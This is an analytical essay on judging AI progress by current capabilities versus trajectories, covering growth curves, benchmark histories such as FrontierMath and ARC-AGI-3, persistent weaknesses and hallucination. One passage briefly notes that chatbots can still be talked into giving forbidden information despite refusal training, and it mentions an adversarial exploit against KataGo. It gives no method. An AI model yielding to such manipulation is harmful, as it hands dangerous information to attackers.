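# Judging AI Progress by Its Trajectory and by Its Current Capabilities

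## Present ability and rate of change as two ways of judging AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) draw on what AI systems can do now and how quickly that has been changing. People who rely on one kind of evidence often reach the opposite conclusion from people who rely on the other, even when they agree on the facts.

A small public bet from 2022 is an example. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew roughly the right objects in the wrong arrangement. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such errors to disappear "with a few months of future research". One of his readers, Vitor, saw them as "the very heart of the issue", arguing that the program had no internal model of the world and that fixing this would be about as hard as building a human-level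 AI.

Alexander and Vitor bet $100 on it, on terms given in Alexander's own account, Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The best image model of 1 June 2025 would get ten tries at each of five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if at least one try was correct in every detail on three of the five. DALL-E 2 managed none. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with Google's Imagen, but outside graders credited it with only one prompt, and in January 2024 they credited DALL-E 3 with two. A gain of one prompt in sixteen months looks close to a standstill, but in June 2025 GPT-4o got all five at the first attempt, and Vitor lost. Alexander was right about the direction of progress, but it took most of three years instead of the few months he had predicted.

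The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that it settled much. The five prompts had been public for years, so they could have entered the training data. In under an hour he found half a dozen other prompts that GPT-4o got wrong, including one for a row of characters with a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels, which it failed four consecutive times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The picture makes Marcus's prediction look less safe, though a single success cannot refute a claim about how easily a critic can find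 failures.

Vitor made a *snapshot judgement*, a conclusion about AI's future based on what systems can or cannot do today. Alexander relied on a *trajectory*, which is how an ability changes over time, including the direction and rate.

People who judge AI by its present ability often assume a rate of change too, but one that is unstated or slow. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT 31 out of 100 on his labour economics exam. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, $500 that no AI would earn an A on five of six such exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 on the same exam, an A. Caplan explained in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have been unsurprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. On this one exam, the improvement he expected to take about six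 years came in a few months. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure GPT-4 could win the bet. He didn't need GPT-4 to win it, because AI had almost six more years to improve.

### Growth shapes and scales

Any argument about how fast AI is changing requires a quantity to track. This is often the score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. The shape of its curve over time also matters.

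*Linear growth* adds the same amount at every step, while *exponential growth* multiplies by the same factor. A special report in the review Inference compares two series that start at 1, one adding 10 at each step and the other doubling. After ten steps, the first has reached 101 and the second 1,024. But the first is ahead for the first five steps, so anyone who judged the two by their values at that point would have picked the wrong one to finish higher.

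A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, growth depends on how much room remains below the ceiling. The last column below doubles at first, like the exponential series, but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Step | Linear (adds 10) | Exponential (doubles) | Sigmoid (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
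| 5 | 51 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 71 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 121 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 151 | 32,768 | 970 |

At step 5 the exponential and the sigmoid differ by about 3 per cent, less than the error in most measurements. By step 15 the exponential is more than thirty times the sigmoid. The *inflection point*, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, comes at half the ceiling in this kind of sigmoid, just before step 10. The curve then flattens into a *plateau*, a period in which an ability improves little or not at all. A plateau can be temporary, as it was for the image models between 2022 and 2024.

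Charts of AI progress often use a *logarithmic scale*, on which each equal distance up the axis represents multiplication by the same number, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. The best-known example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and tracks the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam takes figures from the chart that put this length, at an 80 per cent success rate, at a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours in early 2026. The same numbers that form an even slope on a logarithmic axis would look flat for the first years on an ordinary axis and then rise steeply in the last, so a reader who forgets the scale will mistake exponential growth for steady growth.

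The *doubling time* is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. To turn it into a yearly rate, divide twelve months by the doubling time, which gives the number of doublings in a year, and raise 2 to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

METR (2026) estimated that its task lengths, measured at a 50 per cent success rate, doubled around every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. That is 1.71 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.3 (2^1.71). A doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.33 doublings a year, or a factor of about 10. Halving the doubling time therefore much more than doubles the yearly growth, and the difference compounds. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of about 35. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it would double ten times and grow about a thousandfold, using a rule of thumb that the epidemiologist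 Adam Kucharski recommends in *Exponentially counterintuitive*.

Kucharski also advises people to write down their expectations in advance, because those who fail to imagine exponential growth tend to forget later that they failed. Caplan's bet is useful because it put his prediction on record.

### Freezing a weakness and extending a line

One error is to assume that because a system gets something wrong today, systems of its kind always will. The opposite error is to assume that a quantity will keep doubling indefinitely because it has doubled every few months so far. *Extrapolation*, which means extending a measured trend beyond the period in which it was measured, is a normal forecasting tool, but it becomes an error when nobody asks what would keep the trend going.

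A current fault and a recent trend each need a further premise to support a prediction. Models hallucinate, meaning they present plausible falsehoods as true, but this supports a claim about 2030 only if something will make the fault persist while the models, their training and the software around them all change. Similarly, a score that doubles every few months supports a claim about 2030 only if whatever caused the doublings lasts until then and the score doesn't reach a ceiling first.

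A good fit to past data doesn't show that a trend will continue. In 1960, Time reported that Heinz von Foerster had an equation for world population growth since the time of Christ, which gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. He didn't believe the date and used it to make a point. *End of the world in 2026?* plots newer figures against the equation and confirms that it fit the data of its time well. The equation had no term for finite resources, and the actual population diverged from the curve around 2000. The extrapolation covered less than seven decades, after nearly two thousand years of data, but it required endless doublings because the curve ran to infinity. Doublings are a better measure than years of how far a forecaster is extending a trend.

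The rate of AI progress is also hard to interpret without knowing how far AI still has to go. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which can be very fast and still have most of the ocean ahead of it. Disputes in late 2026 concern both the rate and the remaining distance. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, describes one camp that looks at present market indicators and another that extrapolates exponential trends in test results. Naam objects to the extrapolation because the tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google are more than thirty times shorter than the trend lines imply. But he grants that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Those would take just over two years at 3.6 months each, or just over four years at 7 months each. His more serious objection is therefore about the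 rate. He finds that the lengths of real tasks inside OpenAI have grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening.

### Extrapolating from abilities and reasoning from difficulty

AI cannot yet do some tasks at all, so they offer no trend to extrapolate. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil for the research group Epoch AI, contrasts two methods of forecasting. One is to extrapolate from past abilities and how fast they changed. The other is to reason from what makes a task hard: how much computation the human brain spends on it, how much training data exists, and what it costs to tell a model whether it has succeeded. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. On tasks where every model scores near zero, a straight line through the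 scores might put success decades or centuries away, but he sees no reason to believe that forecast.

His historical cases are forecasts that assumed AI in general would work like the AI of the day. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, estimating which jobs computers might take over, assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which networks learn from examples, removed that need. Economists then described AI as a machine for cheap statistical prediction, shortly before systems that write and draw appeared. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering.

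The most instructive estimate Erdil criticises is the economist Daron Acemoglu's from 2024, that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. Roughly, language models could affect 20 per cent of tasks (weighted by wages), and automating 23 per cent of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks. Costs on those tasks fall by 15 per cent, a productivity gain of about 17.6 per cent, and multiplying that gain by the 4.6 per cent share gives 0.8 per cent. Erdil calls this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better versions of existing language models. But the 20 per cent figure is based on AI's present abilities. If AI came to affect 60 per cent of tasks, the same calculation would give 2.4 per cent, with the other factors unchanged.

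Reasoning from difficulty also has weaknesses, as Erdil's worked example shows. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years of learning. The training of leading AI models had already passed that total, but developers still lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations. Erdil supposes that the human search will need some amount between what people have already used, probably 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and that maximum, with every factor of ten equally likely. That leaves fifteen to nineteen factors of ten. If the computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of them, giving around a 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but then argues that the true figure is significantly higher, since developers can make up for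 a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The brain proves that the tasks are possible, but the date is much less certain. Spreading the odds evenly over factors of ten is a way of expressing ignorance, and 10^45 is a physical limit on what evolution could have used, which may be far above what it needed. With a maximum of 10^35 and a starting point of 10^30, the same steps give 60 per cent. The method also still relies partly on trend lines, because the thousandfold growth in spending is itself an extrapolation.

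### Better at old skills, or able to do new ones

Most of Erdil's failed forecasts were wrong mainly about which things AI would do, and less about how fast it would improve. Michael Dickens's blog essay *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) addresses this difference, arguing that many people expect AI to get better at what it already does, such as coding and research assistance, but to gain no new skills. Dickens considers this a strong prediction that recent history contradicts, although the people who hold it think it is cautious. In 2021 AI could write only short snippets of code, under supervision, and could not do arithmetic reliably. It has written code autonomously since 2025. In mid-2025 it could help with mathematics homework but could not do original research, and by August 2026 it was answering century-old conjectures every week.

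If AI keeps gaining skills, a plan that assigns it the work it does well now and leaves the rest to people may be out of date before the plan is finished. Dickens recalls the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who worked hard to learn how to phrase requests so that models performed well. Within a couple of years, models responded well to plain requests, and the skill had lost most of its value.

This argument also extrapolates, this time from the list of skills AI has gained, so it too depends on whether the pattern will continue. His main examples are code and mathematics, where practice material is plentiful and a computer can often check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about plumbing. Dickens makes no strong prediction that new skills will come, or in what order, though he wouldn't be surprised if robots outperformed the best human electricians by 2029. Erdil does expect a particular order,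 with AI reaching human level first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient method. This favours scientific reasoning over perception and movement. AI should therefore match electricians' manual skills later than scientists' reasoning, although Erdil's argument gives no estimate of how much later.

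## Why a present failure seldom proves a permanent limit

In July 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems to FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, and the best model got about one in twenty right. Anyone who concluded that AI would still be failing at such problems years later was relying on an argument with three steps:

1. Today's systems fail at these problems.
2. The cause of the failure will persist in later systems, and nothing will make up for it.
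3. Later systems will therefore fail at them too.

People usually state the first and third steps but leave the second unstated. The second step is a claim about causes, so nobody can defend it without some idea of why the systems fail.

The words "nothing will make up for it" matter because a system can compensate for a weakness it still has. In his 2023 Second Thoughts essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, Steve Newman recalls that people once assumed a computer would have to master thinking before it could play chess. Programmers then got computers to play decent chess using methods that had very little to do with general intelligence. A sceptic who said early on that computers would lack general intelligence for decades would have been right, but wrong to infer that they would keep losing at chess.

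The premise that a failure will persist also needs a date. A fault that takes eight years to repair may well support a forecast about AI's limits in 2030, but not one about 2040, and the claim that the fault will never be repaired requires much more evidence than either forecast.

A present failure is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because today's systems would have the weakness even if developers were going to fix it in two years. Failed attempts to fix the weakness are much stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a weakness a 20 per cent chance of being lasting, and thinks that ten times as much training would fix a fixable weakness 70 per cent of the time. If the weakness survives the extra training, the chance that it is lasting rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45 per cent. If it also survives a second, unrelated remedy that was just as likely to work, the chance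 rises to about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a critic should want to know what developers have already tried.

### Causes of failure and how to tell them apart

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a paper on the limits of large language models, separates constraints that developers can address within the current design from structural gaps that the design cannot close. That division is too coarse for forecasting, because some repairs within the current design take an afternoon while others need data that nobody has collected. The table below divides the causes of failure more finely. *Compute* means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

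| Cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Too little training or compute | Larger models of the same design, or the same model with more time to work, do steadily better |
| Missing data | New examples of the task raise scores on it, and do much less for unrelated tasks |
| Wrong incentives | Rewarding different behaviour changes the result, although the model knows no more than before |
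| Missing tools or memory | The same model succeeds once the software around it changes |
| A limit of the design | The weakness survives more compute, data and tools, and a different design removes it |
| A limit of principle | A proof that no system could succeed |

Only a mathematically proven limit is permanent by definition. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Few complaints about AI concern limits like this, and such limits give no reason to think that people would do better.

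A limit of the design is the hardest cause to establish, because a critic first has to rule out the causes above. It's also often unclear what counts as the same design. In a later essay for Second Thoughts, Newman describes how OpenAI needed a new way of training, not just a bigger model, to get o1 to sustain a long chain of reasoning. A critic who had said that size alone would never be enough could claim to have been right, but one who had dismissed language models could not, because o1 was still a language model.

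### FrontierMath Tier 4

A faulty test can also lower scores, as happened on FrontierMath Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and then turned it into a question whose answer a computer can mark. At launch, AI had solved only three of the 50 problems across all attempts, and Epoch AI wrote that some might remain unsolved for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The article puts the best score at launch at about 5 per cent. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3 per cent, for OpenAI's o4-mini, and zero for most other leading models. The two figures differ by at most one problem.

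Some of the early failures had nothing to do with mathematics. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, and an interrupted attempt generally counted as wrong. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because more and more of them were reaching the limit. In January 2026 it found that its marking program had rejected correct answers by GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 to one problem. In June 2026 it published a second version of the whole benchmark after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

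The first and last scores on Tier 4 therefore come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if o4-mini had solved all 12 corrected problems in addition to the three it originally solved, it would have solved 15 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI now keeps private, or 37 per cent.

Epoch AI reports that on the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro scored 13 per cent (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), GPT-5.2 Pro 31 per cent (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). On the new version, 量子位 reports 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and, in September 2026, 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to one miss in 41.

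The older models' results on FrontierMath show no sign that answers leaked into training. It is reasonable to suspect a leak, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, with their solutions. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28, and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems, solving 55 per cent of them and 25 per cent of the other 28.

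On the easier tiers, missing tools such as web search explain some of the failures. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that running GPT-5 thirty-two times produced just one solution that no other run had found. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had.

Most of the rise on Tier 4 came with new models. The scores alone can't show how much of that rise was due to compute, data or better training methods, but they do show that whatever caused the earlier failures did not persist. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last problem to be solved. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. That makes it harder to argue that the models are only working around a weakness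 they still have.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8 per cent.

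OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI ran the public games with the reasoning kept and the older history summarised, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

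OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later confirmed the effect on a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on games outside the public set, both with the standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. Each row is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

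| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7 per cent measures how well Astra plays when it must decide for itself what to write down and carry forward, under the same conditions as every other company's model. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games this way. The 99.9 per cent measures how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it. This higher figure is the better guide to whether AI can learn unfamiliar games of this sort, since users can leave the memory on. The lower figure is fairer for comparing different companies' models.

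Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise for two models released so close together. The memory features account for the rest of the gap. A critic who had blamed Sol's 7.8 per cent on an inability to learn new games would have been wrong about part of the cause even before Astra came out.

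In spring 2025, someone predicted on an internet forum that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. Their first reason was that models did so badly on the earlier ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles people find easy. On ARC-AGI-2, the general-purpose GPT models had scored zero or close to it. Only *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had done better, and they still scored below 5 per cent. The forecaster said that a chart of these scores would be mostly a flat line.

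Other users objected that the benchmark's makers had picked tasks AI was bad at, so low scores a few weeks after its release were no surprise. One noted that reasoning models had gone from 0.8 to 4 per cent in about a year. The author replied that a model able to generalise should not need time to catch up with a new test. The author's better point was that people can say "AI is weak now but will soon be strong" at any level of performance, and had been saying it since long before ChatGPT.

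About seventeen months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the successor to ARC-AGI-2, even without its memory features. The low scores of 2025 therefore no longer support the forecast. The forecast may still come true, because it had other grounds, such as AI's small effect on productivity and the slow progress of robots. The author had also said in advance that even a perfect score would not amount to AGI. ARC Prize agrees that Astra's result does not prove AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

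### Original insight and the rest of a 2025 list

A fairer way to test the hidden premise is to use a list of weaknesses that careful people drew up before they knew which would last. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, provides one, compiled for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It lists four weaknesses that kept AI from automating mental work on a large scale "as of September 2025": poor performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and a low capacity for original insight.

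AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, adds that most of the experts interviewed saw the lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. Programs that wrote scientific papers had generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. AISI did not call any of this permanent, and it described what would count as evidence of progress. One sign of progress on insight would be leading journals accepting papers written by AI.

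Evidence of that quality came from mathematics within a year. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives the dates. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem of Paul Erdős's about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten more problems. One settled a central question in group theory by constructing the first known "non-sofic" group. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its prices for Sol.

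Zvi also reports that two models already on the market, Sol and Fable, proved the existence of non-sofic groups once people asked them to. It may have helped that the people asking knew a proof existed. Even so, the case suggests that some apparent limits remain only because nobody has tried the model on the problem.

In mathematics, then, "low capacity for original insight" was out of date by the summer of 2026. It is less clear how far this applies to other subjects. In each of these cases a person had already posed the question, and mathematicians have strict ways of checking an answer. Insight also includes choosing a question worth asking, and having a good idea in a field where it may take ten years to tell that the idea was good. AISI listed tasks that are hard to check as a separate weakness. It explained that models lag on them because developers can't train a model with automatic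 rewards unless a computer can recognise a correct answer, which it can't do for a business strategy, for example. Even in mathematics, the results are mixed. First Proof, a 2026 trial that leading mathematicians organised around problems of interest to the profession, found models useful but "deeply flawed" as research assistants, according to Scientific American.

Progress on the other items on the list has been uneven. AISI wrote that people still did better than models on tasks that took more than a few hours. Models now solve nearly all of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, whose hardest problems take a specialist several days, but these problems don't involve interruptions or change partway through. AISI's example of a messy setting was a vending machine business that Anthropic had one of its Claude models run, which made no profit. A year later, messy settings still seem to be a weakness. Live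 Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a business process that involves several steps and programs.

### Weaknesses that have lasted

In November 2022, the Go program KataGo was one of the strongest players in the world, human or machine. Researchers then found a predictable series of moves that led it into blunders no amateur would make. According to If Anyone Builds It's *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, engineers still could not make it safe against attacks of this kind two years later. This is much better evidence of a lasting limit than a low score on a new benchmark, because people knew about the fault and worked on it, but neither their efforts nor, evidently, greater skill at Go removed it.

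Chatbots have a similar weakness. Developers train them at length to refuse dangerous requests, but users can still talk them into giving the forbidden information, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observed in 2026. General improvement may not help much, partly because an attacker chooses the input. Even if a model handles 9,999 requests in 10,000 correctly, an attacker who can keep trying needs only the remaining one. Average scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a model resists deliberate manipulation. This does not prove that the fault is built into the design, but rising test scores alone are not a good reason to expect it to disappear.

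Irrelevant details have also led models to make mistakes. The Yale Review describes a study in which Apple researchers added such details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025, all the models tested did substantially worse on these versions than on the originals. Those models are now old, and researchers would need to repeat the result on current ones before counting it as a weakness of AI in late 2026.

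Learning from few examples is a more complicated case. The Yale Review quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a problem he called very fundamental. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize similarly expected that AI might solve the games but would need far more trial and error than people. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many.

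That refutes one version of the claim, that AI can't learn the rules of a small new game from little experience, but it barely weakens Sutskever's larger claim. Astra had an enormous amount of training before it saw the first game, which the comparison with people ignores. What a model works out during a session also stays in its notes and doesn't change the model itself. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without *continual learning*, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. AISI saw no natural mechanism for this in current systems, though it pointed to early methods that let a model adjust itself in response to new examples.

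The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, named further shortcomings, including weaker performance in less common languages and trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. It found that researchers were making progress on some of them, but that there was substantial uncertainty about whether all of them would be resolved. A new model can also be worse than the old one at some tasks. According to Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents.

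### Remembering only the successes, or only the failures

People remember the story of Tier 4 because the weakness disappeared so quickly. Anyone who collects such stories will end up believing that every weakness disappears quickly, because weaknesses that persist, such as the Go program's blind spot, get little continuing coverage. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint about AI in mathematics in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems people tried. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

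The remedy is to choose the problems before counting how many are solved. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

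Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, but most of the others remained unsolved after two to five attempts each, and the exercise cost over $220,000 in total. The requirement to use Lean may explain some of the failures. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relies on.

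*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by 29 October. That total includes solutions from any source, and many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Three-quarters of the list was still unsolved, but the number solved had more than tripled in two months. The announcements alone would probably have led a reader to overestimate the total, and the launch results alone to underestimate it.

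Short informal lists of weaknesses can serve the same purpose if they were written early enough. In 2025, the page that describes KataGo's blind spot listed three other weaknesses: a Claude model going in circles in a simple Pokémon game, trouble reading analogue clocks and calendars, and a tendency to give a riddle's famous trick answer even after someone had reworded the riddle to have a plain answer. Sol has since finished a Pokémon game. A fair count would also need current results for the clocks, the riddle and KataGo, which attract much less attention.

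Researchers can also be selective in ways that understate progress. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman argues that specialists in language-processing AI often played down their field's successes to counter hype. He says they meant well but made many misleading or false statements about what the best systems could not do. Tests built from questions that earlier models got wrong make this easy. A low score on such a test partly reflects how its makers chose the questions, so it is weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

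Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. Critics who say a system doesn't work lose credibility when people can see that it does, which makes it harder for them to draw attention to real harms, such as bias in software that screens job applications. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for the effects of later, more capable systems. His argument applies even to people who fear AI, who have, if anything, more reason to want an accurate account of what it can do.

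### What a success leaves open

Overcoming a weakness does not mean that AI is close to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term *first-step fallacy* for the belief that every advance in AI is a step along one continuous path to human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up his criticism in 2021. The belief rests on the unstated assumption that whatever produced the advances so far will also produce the abilities that are still missing.

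In *The AI Progress Paradox*, Newman explains that this mistake comes about because people can see the later difficulties of some problems only after they have solved the earlier ones. Engineers had to get a car to stay in its lane before they could learn how it would cope with windblown rubbish, and it took many more miles to find out about fire scenes, or about pranksters who put traffic cones on the bonnet. One driverless car stopped in wet concrete. By 2023, sixteen years after a promising robot race had set off investment in driverless cars, they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but Newman judged that they were still not ready for general use. Progress had been astounding, but the estimate of the remaining work had grown along with it.

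Newman thought the language models of the time were in a similar position. They did well on many different tests, but a qualified person could have done nearly all the tasks in a few minutes, without background knowledge of a particular workplace and without revising anything. He compared this to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but no reason to expect a victory in the Tour de France.

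Three years later, Newman's argument has held up better than his examples. Astra's two benchmark solutions to Erdős problems took 15 and 16 hours of working time, so AI is no longer limited to a few minutes of work without revision. Newman also doubted that models would acquire long-term memory just by getting bigger. On ARC-AGI-3, software around the model supplied a form of memory, which is consistent with his doubt but also shows that the model's lack of memory can matter little in practice. The need for background knowledge of a particular job has been harder to overcome, and AISI still listed it under adaptability in 2025.

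Newman argues that we should expect weaknesses that nobody has listed yet, and so allow more time for AGI than the known gaps suggest. This gives no reason to believe that any particular weakness will last. He accepts that AI may master individual tasks unexpectedly early, as it did chess, because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

The unevenness of AI's abilities makes both kinds of inference riskier. A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly also do careful bookkeeping, but The Yale Review notes that in AI one skill is a poor guide to similar ones. Performance can differ even between neighbouring technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's combined scale of benchmark results, but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1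 at 167.

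## Whether hallucination is a permanent weakness

A critic who calls hallucination permanent may mean that AI models will never stop producing falsehoods, that they will never produce many fewer, or that they will never be reliable enough to use. One version of the claim that the rate can't reach zero has been proved mathematically. Measurements from 2026 contradict the claim that the rate can't fall. Whether models can be reliable enough depends on what people use them for.

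### Why prediction produces falsehoods

Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), traces such errors to the two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In *post-training*, developers adjust the resulting *base model* to make it more useful and more truthful.

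Pretraining works well where the text has a pattern. Spelling is regular, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word. Birthdays have no pattern, so memorising a million of them wouldn't help someone work out the next one. A base model still has to produce something that looks like a birthday, because it learned from text in which people state birthdays. It would get some wrong even if every statement in the training text were true, and the errors in real training text make the problem worse.

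Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. Any language model can serve as a judge of truth. Take a statement, look up the probability that the model gives it, and accept the statement if that probability is above a set threshold. Then test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random falsehoods. Roughly,

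rate of falsehoods when writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes when judging

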